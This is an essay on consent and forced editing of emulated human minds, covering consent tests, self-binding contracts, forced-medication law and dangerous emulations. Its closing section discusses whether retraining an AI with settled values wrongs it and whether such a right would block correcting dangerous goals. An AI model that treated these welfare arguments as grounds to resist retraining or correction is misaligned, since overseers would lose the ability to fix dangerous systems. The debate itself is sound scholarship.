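Dvorsky's clause protects emulations from manipulation "against their will", but an edit can change the will. Suppose the emulated accountant tells her operator on Monday that she doesn't want anyone to make her loyal to the firm. The operator does it that night anyway, and also makes her approve of the change. On Tuesday she says sincerely that she is glad. The operator has acted against the will she had on Monday but not the one she has now.

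An operator who edits a brain emulation can remove the person's objection to the edit along with whatever they were trying to protect, whereas victims of most wrongs, such as theft, still object afterward. A rule about consent therefore has to specify when to ask and which version of the person to ask.

### Four tests

Lawmakers could require consent before the edit, approval afterwards, or both. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a fourth test, in which an earlier saved state of the person observes the effects of an edit and then approves or vetoes it. The operator would save the accountant's state before the edit and restart it later, so that her unedited version could see how the edit had changed her.

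The table applies the four tests to three edits. The first gives the accountant a new loyalty. The second removes a gambling addiction from someone who resists losing it but is glad once it is gone. The third improves the memory of someone who wanted the edit but later regrets it because she can no longer forget an insult.

| Edit | Consent beforehand | Approval afterwards | Both | Saved-state approval |
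|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, with approval of it | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |
| Removing the addiction | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Uncertain |
| Better memory | Allowed | Forbidden | Forbidden | Probably forbidden |

Requiring consent beforehand gives the right answer about loyalty. It also allows the memory edit, which seems fair to the operator, who did what the person asked. Her regret is a good reason to undo the edit if she wants that, but it doesn't mean the operator wronged her by making it.

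Requiring approval both before and after an edit is the most cautious test, and it forbids all three edits. Nobody can know whether the edited person will approve until the edit is made, so in practice the test would permit only a trial that the operator had to reverse if she objected. An operator could still get around the test with a series of small edits. The first might make the accountant enjoy the office more. She might agree to it and be pleased with the result, which would make her readier to accept the next one. After twenty such edits she could be as loyal as the operator wanted, having approved each one before and after. A court should therefore ask what she would have thought of the whole series before it began.

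### Why approval afterwards is weak evidence

In *A Defense of Subsequent Consent*, the philosopher Eric Chwang (2009) gives the main defence of approval afterwards. He argues that consenting to something means not minding it, in the sense of giving up any claim to compensation, and that people can do this after the event as well as before. Being glad about the event doesn't amount to consent. If a prankster throws someone's bag into a river and it happened to contain a poisonous scorpion, the owner can be glad and still demand payment for the bag.

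Chwang accepts that consent produced by brainwashing doesn't count. When brainwashing changes a person's opinion, he thinks the earlier opinion should carry more weight. He also thinks consent has no force if its cause bypassed the person's rational faculties. This disqualifies the accountant's approval, because the operator wrote it directly into her brain. The former gambler's approval might still count if the edit removed only her craving and left her to make up her own mind about the edit. But the distinction is less clear if an operator gives the accountant a false memory that the firm once saved her daughter's life and leaves her to reason her way to loyalty.

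In *Can Consent be Irrevocable?*, the philosopher Angela Sun (2025) denies that later approval can substitute for consent. Sun imagines a patient who needs an operation on his broken nose and clearly refuses any cosmetic work. His surgeon, who is very good at predicting whether patients will like the results, does the cosmetic work anyway. The patient wakes up and loves his new nose, but the surgeon has still seriously wronged him. An operator who had tried an edit on copies of an emulation could predict its approval even more reliably, but that wouldn't amount to permission either. Chwang may agree about such cases, since he allows that in something as intimate as sex, a refusal can outweigh consent given at another time, and changing someone's loyalties seems at least as intimate.

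Later approval is also no guide to which edit to choose. Harman (2009), in *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning*, describes a drug that would lead her to make terrible choices while leaving her happy with them and glad she had taken it. She has no reason to take it. She also points out that people can sometimes predict they will be glad whichever option they choose. A teenager deciding whether to conceive a child and a couple deciding about treatment for their deaf baby may be in this position. If being glad later showed that a choice was right, two incompatible choices would both be right. An operator could create this situation whenever it liked by making the accountant loyal either to her employer or to its competitor, since she would be glad afterwards in either case.

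### Changes that protect themselves

An emulation might also choose an edit that leaves it unable to want the edit undone. Bostrom and Shulman worry that badly informed people may change their motives without foreseeing the drawbacks, and that their new motives will then make them unwilling to change back. For instance, someone who edits herself to care only about work may later see no point in recovering her old friendships.

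Something similar has happened by accident in medicine. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* describes a man with electrodes in his brain for a movement disorder. Nine months after the first operation, his doctors switched on two contacts together to treat his remaining symptoms. A week after he left hospital, his family reported that he was preoccupied with gambling and constantly irritable. He refused to come back for an adjustment, and psychiatrists assessed him only after the police stopped him for dangerous driving. When the doctors turned the device off, his movement symptoms returned immediately but the mania continued.

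Unlike these doctors, an operator could restore an emulation's old files exactly, but the edited person might object to that as strongly as the man objected to an adjustment.

Bostrom and Shulman would allow some such changes. They think edits could help people break unwanted habits, resist temptation and keep their promises, and some of these benefits depend on the change being hard to reverse. For example, a promise gives little assurance if the person who made it can edit it away the next day. They generally advise against making too many permanent choices early, especially ones that might accidentally remove the will to reverse them.

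They also propose stronger standards for informed consent and restrictions on certain kinds of edit. These would help against pressure from employers, families and political movements, which the saved-state test would do little to stop. If the accountant accepts a loyalty edit to keep her job, her saved state has the same debts and the same boss, and will probably accept it too. Bostrom and Shulman are particularly concerned about pressure to adopt extreme loyalty to a faction, because rival factions might respond in kind. A limit on loyalty edits could prevent this even where each person had agreed.

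### The saved-state veto

Asking a state saved before the edit has an advantage, because the edit can't have produced its answer. But Bostrom and Shulman mention the procedure in a single line, and most of the difficulties are in its details.

The closest existing case is a patient with a brain stimulator, whom doctors can ask the same question with the device on and off. *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making* (Meier and D'Sa, 2025) describes a hypothetical patient, Ruth, who has Parkinson's disease and bowel cancer. With her stimulator on, her mood is low and she turns down a difficult operation to remove the cancer. With it off, she feels able to cope with the operation. Both times, she understands the options and is legally competent to decide.

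Meier and D'Sa consider five ways to handle such a disagreement. Doctors could follow the choice the patient makes in her usual state, her latest choice, or her earliest one. They could record her reasons in each state and show them to her in the other. Or they could adjust the treatments on offer until she chooses the same one either way. Meier and D'Sa don't recommend one method for every case, partly because Ruth's stimulator is always either on or off, so she has no neutral position from which to compare her two sets of reasons.

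Emulation would make the comparison easier in some ways. Ruth can't be in both states at once, but an operator could run the edited accountant alongside her saved state and let them argue. Ruth also remembers what she decided last time, so switching the device off doesn't quite return her to her earlier condition, whereas a restarted saved state would have no memories of the edited period. But neither version of the accountant would be neutral enough to settle the argument, since one would have the edit and the other wouldn't.

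Whoever chooses the saved state could largely determine the verdict. An operator might pick one from the evening after a generous bonus, or from just after an earlier, unnoticed edit. The accountant should therefore choose it herself, before the first edit in the series. This works less well for the gambler, because a saved state from last week has the same craving, which may lead it to veto the edit. She would need one from a time when she could think clearly about gambling. Chwang cites the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that a person's most voluntary decision should prevail, but doubts that this always works. He imagines a creature that has always liked wearing its red hat. During its only five minutes of lucidity, it decides that the hat is demeaning and asks never to wear it again. It isn't obvious that those five minutes should govern the rest of its life.

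The operator could also restart the saved state repeatedly until it approved the edit. If it would approve after one in five ways of presenting the results, ten independent attempts would give the operator an 89 per cent chance of at least one approval. Any rule would have to limit the number of attempts or count the refusals. Someone other than the operator or the edited accountant should present the results, because an accountant who wanted to stay edited would know how to persuade her former self.

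The veto's authority should also expire. Sun discusses Parfit's story of a young nobleman with socialist ideals who signs a document that will give his future inheritance to the peasants. Only his wife can revoke it, and he makes her promise not to, even if he asks her to when he is older. In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks she could plausibly feel committed to two different people. Sun adds that the older man's request carries weight, which it wouldn't if his younger self had full authority over him. An emulation's younger self could have more power than the young nobleman, because someone could restart it at any time and ask for a new ruling. A 20-year-old could then overrule a 60-year-old with forty more years of experience.

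Two limits would make this less likely. The veto should apply only to edits, so that a saved state can't reverse opinions the person reached through ordinary living. It should also last only for a short trial agreed in advance, perhaps a month. After that, the saved state could still give evidence about what the person used to want, but could no longer veto the edit. The trial would have to start when the review became possible, or an operator could hide an edit until the deadline passed.

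Even a prompt veto harms someone. If the operator restores the accountant's old files, the edited woman loses a month of her life and her new values. She may object, in which case reversing the edit is also an edit against someone's will. If the edit stays, the operator must decide what to do with the restarted saved state, which has become a second person who wants to continue. An agreement before the trial would help, because both versions would remember making it. Meier and D'Sa's fifth method might avoid the conflict in milder cases. The woman who regrets her improved memory might accept a version that lets insults fade, and so might her saved state.

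### Engineered consent

Bostrom and Shulman warn that informed consent doesn't reliably protect even digital minds as capable as an adult human if someone has engineered the consent. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) gives a detailed example in which a fictional company builds Emma, an emulation based on averaged scans of thousands of people. Whenever she makes a choice the company dislikes, it erases her memory, adjusts her brain and tests her again. Eventually she holds the values it wants, and they feel authentic to her. The company also gives her a strong aversion to thinking about her own values.

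Bradley and Saad doubt that the company could excuse its treatment of Emma by getting her consent. She couldn't have consented beforehand to the process that made her willing to consent. Her consent would also have to be informed, but the company's tests depend on deceiving her. Because her mind changes so much, her agreement at one stage doesn't show that she would agree at the next. They would also demand stronger evidence of consent than usual, since the treatment would normally do severe harm and mainly benefits others. Doctors also require more evidence of consent from someone who offers a kidney to a stranger than from a patient having a routine procedure.

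The accountant has one advantage over Emma. She had her own values before anyone edited her, so there is an earlier opinion to consult.

Consent can also mislead when nobody has edited anyone. Suppose a company asks 10,000 people whether they would accept any edit it chose, and only one says yes. The company makes a million copies of that person. It can now truthfully say that all its workers consented, although 9,999 of the people it asked refused. Bostrom and Shulman fear that demand for unusually compliant people could create an enormous exploited underclass this way. None of the four tests would prevent it, because the copies would agree before and after each edit, and their saved states would be just as compliant.

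Protecting these copies would take limits that don't depend on consent. One could fairly object that a law telling one unusually obliging person how to live treats a willing adult like a child, but lawmakers could limit the copying instead. Bostrom and Shulman want to regulate how digital minds reproduce, partly to stop firms from creating minds whose lives won't be good enough. They also oppose creating minds that would probably live in misery, even if those minds would be glad to exist. By the same reasoning, an operator shouldn't make an existing person miserable and content to be so.

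### Binding oneself in advance

People sometimes want others to ignore their later objections. Ulysses wanted to hear the Sirens without steering towards them, so he had his crew tie him to the mast and told them not to release him however much he begged. Psychiatrists and ethicists use the term *Ulysses contract* for an agreement in which a patient authorises treatment that they expect to refuse when ill.

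Ruhr-Universität Bochum describes a self-binding directive for people with bipolar disorder, who may spend far too much money during manic episodes. While well, they can ask to be admitted to hospital, even if they later object, when a partner or friend notices certain behaviour. They can also say which treatments they want or refuse. Matthé Scholten, who studies these directives, thinks they can increase patients' autonomy, prevent financial and social harm, and improve their relationships.

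Ulysses contracts are hardest to defend when the patient is still competent to refuse. *How to Justify Enforcing a Ulysses Contract* (2008) argues that respecting someone's autonomy doesn't mean looking back to their past wishes, or merely giving them what they want now. *Ulysses Contracts in psychiatric care* (2019) defends the contracts for people with severe recurring illness who have relapsed before. One of its arguments is that competence comes in degrees, so someone who passes the usual test may still be less able to decide than they were when they signed.

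*Protecting autonomy as authenticity using Ulysses contracts* (2005) defends these contracts on the grounds that they protect a patient's authenticity rather than their self-control. This defense is hard to apply to an emulation like Emma, whose values feel authentic to her even though the company installed them. Meier and D'Sa find a similar problem with brain stimulators, which can become part of a patient's identity over time. The choice a patient makes with the stimulator on may therefore be the authentic one.

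Sun's objection to such commitments starts from a real event. On the day she was to jump into a canyon on a rope, Jessica told her boyfriend Clayton to push her if she couldn't do it herself. At the edge she was terrified and repeatedly told him not to. He pushed her anyway, and afterwards she was glad. Sun thinks he wronged her, because she had withdrawn her consent. Fear is a legitimate reason to change one's mind, and people tend to underestimate it while they are calm.

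Jessica agreed beforehand and approved afterwards, so Clayton's push would pass even the strictest of the three simpler tests. If Sun is right, those tests must also require that the person isn't objecting at the time of the edit. Sun accepts that others may sometimes have to override an objection, for instance by keeping a suicidal patient in hospital. But she thinks the guilt they feel afterwards is a sign that they have infringed something important.

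Suppose the gambler signs an instruction on a clear-headed day: if she ever loses a month's wages, the operator should remove her craving whatever she says. If she then objects, the instruction is good evidence of what she values, but it is weaker than the psychiatric version, in which a bipolar patient authorises temporary treatment and can judge it after recovering. After a permanent edit, only the edited gambler is left to judge. The instruction would be easier to defend if the edit suppressed the craving for a few weeks and then wore off. It should also specify the edit and let a friend decide whether the condition has been met, because an operator could otherwise draft an instruction that applied whenever she complained.

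Some people have good reason to choose a state in which they can no longer make their own decisions. Meier and D'Sa report a patient whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but impaired his decision-making so badly that he had to enter a psychiatric hospital. His doctors switched it off and discussed the options with him, and he decided to have it switched on again and live in the hospital. A rule that accepted consent only from people who would remain able to withdraw it would have denied him this relief.

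### Consent before the scan

Before scanning people, a company might ask them to agree to later edits, perhaps in return for a cheaper scan. An emulation can't agree to anything before it exists, but Chomanski thinks that if the emulation is the same person who was scanned, that person could arrange protection for their emulated life in advance. By the same reasoning, they might also be able to sign that protection away.

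Philosophers disagree about whether someone would survive if a machine destroyed their body and built an identical one elsewhere. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophy faculty accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies.

The company's agreement looks weak on either view. If the emulation is a new person, someone else signed for it, and if it is the same person, it can still change its mind and has good reason to. Sun gives the example of agreeing to wear a particular dress to a gala a year from now. You can know everything about the dress without knowing whether you will be pregnant by then or have different tastes. Someone who has never been an emulation knows even less about what they will want as one. A service contract that the emulation can't leave would make this worse, because the emulation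 couldn't in practice act on its change of mind.

Consent given before the scan would be more useful for repairs. An emulation might wake up confused because the scan missed some of its connections, and be unable to say whether it wants them restored. The law in England and Wales requires doctors to take all practicable steps to help patients make a decision before treating them as unable to make it. An operator could similarly use the person's earlier instructions to make the smallest repair that would let the emulation answer, then ask it about the rest.

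### When copies disagree

If an emulated accountant agrees to an edit on Monday and the operator copies her on Tuesday, both the original and the copy remember agreeing. The operator could reasonably rely on that agreement until one of them objects. After that, the operator needs a separate answer from each, and even ten copies who want the edit can't consent for one who refuses.

An original may have strong views about its copies' values. Shulman imagines an emulation, A, that creates B and C and cares about them equally. A's wishes will probably be best served if B and C also care equally about each other, so A has a reason to edit them. If A accepts the edit herself before making the copies, she changes only her own mind, and B and C start with the edited values. If she waits until they are running, she needs permission from both, and by then C may put her own interests first.

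Members of Shulman's superorganisms agree to be deleted before their values can drift, which prevents disagreement. Suppose a copy agrees at nine in the morning but no longer wants to die at five. On Sun's view of consent, her refusal at five should prevail, even though the arrangement was meant to prevent such changes of mind. The group couldn't enforce the agreement against her, so the arrangement would work only for members who didn't change their minds.

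### Giving up the right for good

An emulation short of money might permanently sell its power to decide which edits to allow. The buyer could then use that power as often as it liked.

Sun accepts that people can give up property for good. Someone who gives away a book can't later withdraw consent to the new owner keeping it. She argues that consent to what others do to one's body is different, because a person needs to be able to protect her body at the moment someone acts on it, and her earlier self has no authority to take that ability away. Sun doesn't discuss emulations, but her argument seems to apply at least as well to direct changes to a mind, because an edit can alter the judgement a person would use to protect herself.

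The accountant could still consent to a particular permanent edit, as long as she could refuse until it happened, just as a patient can consent to having a leg amputated. But she couldn't give valid consent to unknown future edits that would go ahead despite her objections. If she signed such an agreement, the buyer would have permission only until she withdrew it. The buyer's first edit might remove her wish to withdraw, so the operator would need fresh consent before every edit, including the first.

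A defender of free contracts could point out that this might leave some poor emulations worse off, because they would get a much lower price for a promise they could break. But the law needn't let them keep the money if they back out. Chwang thinks a seller who agrees to part with his Beatles albums deserves less freedom to change his mind than someone who agrees to sex. Courts could draw a similar distinction between the payment and the edit. If the accountant took the money and then refused the edit, a court could order her to repay it but not to go through with the edit.

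## When editing against a person's will might be justified

A court might refuse to make the accountant go through with an edit she had sold, but still order one for another reason, such as to stop her from killing someone. Dvorsky's clause has no exceptions. Stronger considerations can override Douglas's version of the right, but that leaves open which ones are strong enough.

States already alter some people's minds by force, mostly with psychiatric drugs, and often because nothing else will work in time. A hospital can't pause a violent patient's brain while doctors decide what to do, but an operator can pause an emulation. The operator can also isolate it by cutting its outside connections, or restore it from an earlier saved state. Restoring replaces the person's current mind, so it is also an edit. The table shows what these options would achieve in four difficult cases.

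| Case | Pausing | Isolating | Restoring | What only another edit could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In agony from a scanning fault | Stops the pain, but also the life | Doesn't help | Doesn't help if every saved state has the fault | Repair the fault |
| Severely ill and refusing treatment | Prevents harm but treats nothing | Protects others, but may worsen the illness | May remove the illness, along with everything since | Treat the illness and keep the memories |
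| Convicted of a crime | Postpones the problem | Protects the public | Erases the memory of the crime but not its causes | Change the offender's motives |
| About to hurt someone | Stops almost any attack | Stops attacks that need a connection | May bring back someone with the same plan | Very little |

### Forced medication in American law

Walter Harper, a convicted robber with a serious mental illness, took antipsychotic drugs voluntarily for years and then refused them in November 1982. Staff at a Washington State centre for mentally ill prisoners medicated him anyway for about a year. He challenged this in court, and in *Washington v. Harper* (1990) the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a state may medicate a prisoner against his will if he has a serious mental illness and is dangerous to himself or others, and if the treatment is in his medical interest. The state doesn't have to show that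 he is incompetent to decide, or work out what he would choose if he were well.

The ruling relied heavily on the prison's procedures. Only a psychiatrist could order the drugs. A prisoner who refused them got a hearing before a psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of whom was treating him at the time. He could call witnesses and question the staff, with help from an independent adviser. If the committee approved the drugs, it had to review the case again after seven days, and the treating psychiatrist then had to report every two weeks. Washington's supreme court had called for a full hearing before a judge, but the U.S. Supreme Court thought medical professionals might protect a prisoner's interests better.

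In *Sell v. United States* (2003), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether the government could medicate a defendant against his will so that he could stand trial. Charles Sell, a dentist with a history of delusions, was charged with fraud, and the justices assumed he was not dangerous. They ruled six to three that forced medication could be allowed, but only if the charges are serious, the treatment is medically appropriate, and side effects are substantially unlikely to make the trial unfair. A court must also consider less intrusive alternatives and find that the drugs are necessary to significantly further an important government interest in the trial.

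Justice Stephen Breyer wrote that cases meeting this test "may be rare", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *To stand trial, defendants can be medicated by force*. But the majority declined to recognise a fundamental right to refuse medication. FindLaw's *Medicating the Mentally Ill for Trial and Execution* quotes an earlier opinion by Justice Anthony Kennedy, who thought prosecutors should have to make "an extraordinary showing" before medicating someone for trial.

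These tests would be harder to meet if the person were an emulation. Harper lost partly because the justices weren't persuaded that physical restraint or seclusion would protect his rights with minimal burden on the prison. An emulation could suggest a pause, which needs no guards and costs less than running it. An operator who still wanted to edit it would have to explain why a pause wasn't enough.

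The procedures would also need adapting. Harper's prison had to give him 24 hours' notice of a hearing and couldn't medicate him during that time. For an emulation running at 100 times human speed, 24 hours would feel like 100 days. If the operator slowed the emulation to a hundredth of human speed, it would have less than 15 minutes to prepare its case. The law should therefore measure notice in the emulation's own time and also give any human lawyers enough time to work.

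An emulation should also be able to appeal before the edit. The U.S. Supreme Court let Sell appeal before his trial because by the time of the trial he would already have been forcibly medicated, and an acquittal couldn't undo that.

### An emulation in agony

Suppose a scan misses many of the connections that dampen pain. The emulation wakes in agony and can't understand questions. The operator should pause it at once, which ends the pain without altering the mind. But a paused emulation can't say what it wants, and pausing it forever would be much like letting it die. Someone has to edit it if it is ever going to live without agony.

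The pause gives the operator time to check whether the connections are visible in the original images of the brain. If the tracing software overlooked them, the images show how to repair the fault.

Guessing would be much worse. If each attempted repair has a one in ten chance of working, and the operator tests each on a fresh copy for a minute, then on average nine copies will each spend a minute in agony before one wakes without pain. Where possible, the operator should first try repairs on a part of the brain model too small to feel anything.

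It may also be hard to tell whether a repair has worked. Bradley and Saad note that Emma would spend much of her development in states far outside the normal human range, where neuroscientists might not know whether she was suffering. Her makers would also have more reason to stop her from appearing to suffer than to stop her suffering. An operator could make the same mistake by stopping an emulation's screams but not its pain. Switching off pain altogether isn't safe either, since Bradley and Saad expect that disabling a mind's pain centre would impair how it functions. The best check is to ask the emulation once a minimal repair lets it answer.

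This edit doesn't override a refusal, so even a strict reading of "against their will" permits it. But if the person had said before the scan that they would rather never wake than have anyone alter their mind, the operator should leave the emulation paused, just as a doctor should respect an adult's advance refusal of a life-saving operation.

### An emulation that refuses treatment

Suppose the accountant becomes severely psychotic. She believes someone is putting thoughts into her head, and refuses treatment because she thinks the doctors are involved.

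An emulation who believes that her operator is secretly editing her mind might be right, even though a similar belief in a human would be a familiar symptom of psychosis. Before she is treated, somebody other than the operator should compare her files with earlier saved states and look for edits. Otherwise an operator could secretly edit her, wait for her to complain, and use the complaint as grounds for editing her again.

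If an emulation really is ill but can still understand the choice and isn't dangerous, its refusal should stand. Harper's case doesn't support forcing treatment on it, because the test required danger. The prison's policy also covered people who were "gravely disabled", such as those who couldn't meet their own needs for health or safety. An emulation might stop paying for the computer it runs on, but someone else could pay the bill without editing its mind.

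An ill emulation's refusal to be edited is harder to respect if she can't understand what she is refusing. Pausing her would protect her but wouldn't make her better, and she would miss whatever happened in the meantime. Isolating her might make the illness worse, especially if it also cut her off from sights and sounds. The operator could restore a state saved two months earlier, before she became ill, but she would lose those two months and might fall ill again if the cause was already in her brain model.

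A temporary edit may be the least bad option when an emulation cannot understand a decision about her treatment. The operator could simulate the effects of an antipsychotic drug in her running state until she could understand the decision, and then ask her whether to continue. If she refused while competent, the operator should let the effects wear off, unless she was dangerous or had signed a self-binding directive.

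After his year on the drugs, Harper moved to another prison, where he took none. He deteriorated and was back at the centre within a month. Because the drugs' effect on his mind wore off, a reviewer who thought the treatment was wrong could end that effect by stopping the drugs. Reviewers could not do the same for a permanent edit to the accountant's brain model. Antipsychotic drugs can also cause lasting movement disorders, so the comparison isn't perfect, but the case for forced medication is much weaker as a case for forced permanent edits.

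### A convicted offender

Kamil Muzyka has asked whether courts would sentence criminal emulations to death or forcibly modify their data as rehabilitation. Muzyka's 2014 paper on the subject, *The Outline of Personhood Law Regarding Artificial Intelligences and Emulated Human Entities*, considers what would follow from giving such beings personhood.

American law on forced medication offers little support for editing a mentally healthy emulation to make it more law-abiding. In Washington v. Harper, the prisoner had a serious mental illness, and the state had to show that the drugs were in his medical interest. Sell v. United States was about medicating a defendant to make him fit for trial. Neither ruling lets a state alter a mentally healthy prisoner to make him more law-abiding.

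Douglas has questioned the common view that a state may never impose a medical intervention on an offender without consent. He notes that most people think a state may imprison a serious offender, although this severely restricts the offender's freedom to move around and meet people. They presumably think the crime weakened the offender's right to those freedoms. Anyone who accepts this has to explain why the same crime leaves the offender's right over their body and brain fully intact. Douglas doubts that the usual explanations succeed, but this doesn't show that states should start altering offenders' brains.

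The legal scholar Elizabeth Shaw has objected that some direct brain interventions would treat offenders as objects to adjust. Bublitz and Merkel's distinction between direct and indirect interventions suggests another objection. Prison changes people too, but through experience, and a prisoner can think about that experience and reject the lesson. A dissident jailed under an unjust law can leave prison still believing that the law is unjust, but if the state edited her instead, she might come to agree with the law.

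Wrongful convictions make editing prisoners against their will harder to justify. A state can release an innocent prisoner and compensate her, although it can't return the lost years. If it had edited her values, it could also offer to restore them, but she might no longer want the old ones. The state would also have changed the minds of the people best placed to expose a bad conviction or a bad law.

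Douglas's comparison is most persuasive when prison is terrible. Someone might reasonably think that ten years in a violent prison is worse than a drug that makes an offender less aggressive. But a prison for emulations could be a pleasant virtual town with no connection to the outside. Bradley and Saad rightly say that freedom within such a place wouldn't justify confining someone innocent, but that objection doesn't apply to a convicted offender. If isolation protects the public and isn't cruel, there is little need for a forced edit.

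An owner might want the same edit for a different reason. In *The Right to be Uploaded*, Muzyka (2013) expects that if the law treated emulations as property and people used them as servants, owners would have to alter them severely to remove aggression or depression, leaving them "somewhat lobotomized". He also describes a status in which emulations have some rights but aren't legal persons, and the law prohibits harmful alterations. That rule might not protect an offender, since a court could easily describe an edit that makes someone calmer and more honest as beneficial.

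A court could offer the edit as an alternative to prison instead of imposing it. An offender who hates her own violent temper might have good reason to accept, and refusing her the option would not help her. But a court that controls how fast an emulation runs could easily turn the offer into a threat. It could run her at 1,000 times human speed and make her serve a 1,000-year sentence in one calendar year. Almost anybody would agree to an edit to avoid that, so their agreement would do little to justify it. The alternative should be the sentence she would have received if no edit were available, measured in the time she experiences.

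Whether an edit is justified also depends on what it does. The bioethicist Linda MacDonald-Glenn told Gizmodo that if someone else has predetermined your choices, nobody can ascribe moral value to "decisions that aren't really your own". By that standard, an edit that made theft unthinkable would protect shopkeepers but wouldn't make the offender any more honest. An edit that only weakened sudden rages would still leave the offender to decide how to behave.

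Restoring an offender from a backup made before the crime would be a poor response to it. She would not remember what she had done, but she would have the same temper and grudge. The victim would also lose the chance of an apology from someone who remembered committing the crime.

Courts would also have to decide which copies to punish. Bostrom and Shulman support their idea of shared responsibility by comparing copies to one person at different times, since the law can hold a woman responsible at 50 for what she did at 40. This seems reasonable for copies made after the crime, because each remembers planning and committing it. A copy made a year before the crime may have the same temper but has done nothing wrong, so editing it for its temper would punish it for a crime it might commit.

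### An immediate danger to others

Suppose an emulated engineer is about to open the gates of a dam and flood a town. If the operator can edit her, it can almost certainly pause her. Pausing her is faster and more reliable, and it doesn't require anyone to know which of her connections sustain the plan. The usual self-defence argument allows only the force needed to stop an attack, so it would justify pausing her but not editing her.

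Future danger is a weaker justification. Bradley and Saad consider whether the company that made Emma could defend destroying versions of her as self-defence. They point out that many were too confused to threaten anybody, and that even the competent ones posed no immediate and significant threat. They compare destroying them to assassinating innocent scientists whose abilities might one day cause a catastrophe. The company also knowingly created the danger, which makes self-defence a poor excuse. The same objections apply to editing an emulation because of what it might do later.

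If the engineer stays paused for fifty years, she will lose her friends and her place in the world without a trial. So the operator should restart her in isolation as soon as it can do so safely, and let a court decide whether she is ill, guilty or neither.

In some cases, a pause would make things worse. Suppose the engineer has programmed the gates to open unless she enters a code every hour. Pausing her would then flood the town. If nobody could disable the gates or evacuate people in time, the operator might consider raising her level of a simulated chemical to make her more trusting, so that she gave up the code. Such an edit might not work, and a crude one might make her forget the code.

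If thousands of people would drown unless an emulation revealed a secret, temporarily editing the emulation to extract it seems justified, provided that the operator reverses the edit afterwards and answers for it in court. The right is therefore not absolute. But this justification depends on there being a deadline, on nobody else knowing the secret, and on the edit reliably extracting it. An operator who relies on it should have to prove all three.

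### Minds inside a mind

Bostrom and Shulman warn that a powerful digital mind, unlike a human, might create conscious beings inside itself and abuse them, which they call "mind crime". Because this could happen entirely in private thought, they suggest that the law may need to monitor and restrict harms there. They think freedom of thought, speech and reproduction all need adapting for minds with superhuman abilities, much as campaign finance laws may limit the speech of billionaires.

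An ordinary human emulation probably couldn't commit this crime on its own. A novelist's characters don't seem to have experiences of their own, and an emulated novelist would have the same kind of brain. But an emulation might connect extra computing power to its mind and run another person there. Bostrom and Shulman describe a digital actor whose "method acting" produces an inner character that really suffers, while the actor feels fine.

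Pausing the abuser would be less useful here than at the dam, because it would also pause the victims without freeing them. Rescuers would have to copy the victims out and remove them from the abuser's files. This would alter those files by force, but it seems justified for the same reason that police may break into a house to free a captive. A victim with their own thoughts isn't part of the abuser's mind, even if both are stored together, so the rescue could leave the abuser's memories and motives alone. If the two shared many simulated neurons, rescuers might be unable to free the victim without damaging the abuser, and the case for acting would depend on how badly the victim was suffering.

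Monitoring would affect far more people than rescues would, since nobody can see from outside which minds contain victims. The authorities could limit the intrusion by checking how much computing power each emulation uses before they read any thoughts. Bostrom and Shulman think significant consciousness requires significant computation. If they are right, an emulation that uses only the computing power its own brain model needs probably has no room for a second person.

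### AI systems made by training

Dvorsky's 2017 list in Gizmodo extends the right to any AI past a threshold of personhood. This creates a problem that human emulations don't have, because such an AI's motives come from training. If the right were unlimited, developers who discovered a dangerous goal after the system had passed the threshold couldn't correct it without consent. Bostrom and Shulman think designing an AI to have particular motives isn't generally wrong, although some ways of doing it may be. Training a system that doesn't yet have a will overrides nothing, but retraining one with settled values is more like editing an emulation against its will. Because training is gradual, there may be no clear moment when design ends and editing begins.

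Bradley and Saad argue that aligning such a system, which means making its goals fit human values, could wrong it in much the same ways as it would wrong Emma. They think even a 1 per cent chance that a being like Emma has interests comparable to a human's would call for a justification. A company might answer that less scrupulous rivals would otherwise win the race, but if every company reasoned like this, they would create the race they feared. Bradley and Saad suggest considering a moratorium on more advanced systems until there is an adequate plan for both safety and ethical treatment, and don't conclude that developers should release unaligned systems. In *AI Welfare Risks*, Moret (2025) similarly argues that restricting an AI's behaviour, or training it by reinforcement learning (rewarding some behaviours over others), could harm it, and sees a partial tension between avoiding these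 harms and safety.

The conflict would largely disappear if developers could make systems that wanted to do what people asked. Robert Long, who studies AI welfare, said in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that he didn't expect this to work out so well. Bostrom and Shulman suggest saving the states of early AI systems so that people could compensate them later for restrictions imposed for public safety. This would be better than nothing, but a saved state can't consent to the restrictions, and the compensation depends on someone keeping the promise later. A developer who takes the right seriously therefore has a strong reason to settle a system's motives before it could plausibly be a person, and to stop or isolate a dangerous system while deciding whether anything short of retraining would work.

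## How existing law would treat an edit

No country's law recognises a right like Dvorsky's, so anyone who objected to an edit today would have to rely on laws written for other purposes. Suppose technicians scanned the accountant's brain after she died, and her daughter now pays a hosting company to run the emulation. The accountant keeps complaining about slow service. Without asking her or her daughter, the company changes her brain model so that slow service no longer bothers her. The daughter notices that her mother has become oddly placid, and an engineer admits what the company did.

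### Who could sue

The accountant probably couldn't bring a claim herself, because courts hear claims from legal persons and she isn't one. *From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) explains that most legal systems recognise two kinds of legal person. Natural persons have legal personality simply because they are human, while juridical persons, such as companies, have it because the law gives it to them. The accountant has a human past but no human body, and no legislature has given emulations personality. Most recent scholarship concerns AI systems rather than emulations. According to *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025), AI systems count as objects everywhere the law has ruled on the matter, and a court with no closer precedent would probably start from that classification.

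The accountant could reply that she is the same woman as before and never stopped being a natural person. Some philosophers would take this seriously, but the registrar would already have recorded her death. Alexander and colleagues quote a United Nations definition under which legal identity normally begins with the registration of a birth and ends with the registration of a death. The definition also lets an official authority confer legal identity on someone who has no birth record. That might allow emulations to obtain legal identity, although the drafters presumably had in mind living people with unregistered births.

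If a legislature decided to help her, the kind of legal personality it gave her would matter a great deal. Alexander and colleagues say that the law creates corporate persons but merely recognises human ones, whose rights rest on facts about their nature. Anyone recognised as a human person automatically has basic rights under international law and most national laws, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. A company can own things and go to court, but its owners can reorganise it or wind it up, and nobody thinks this wrongs the company.

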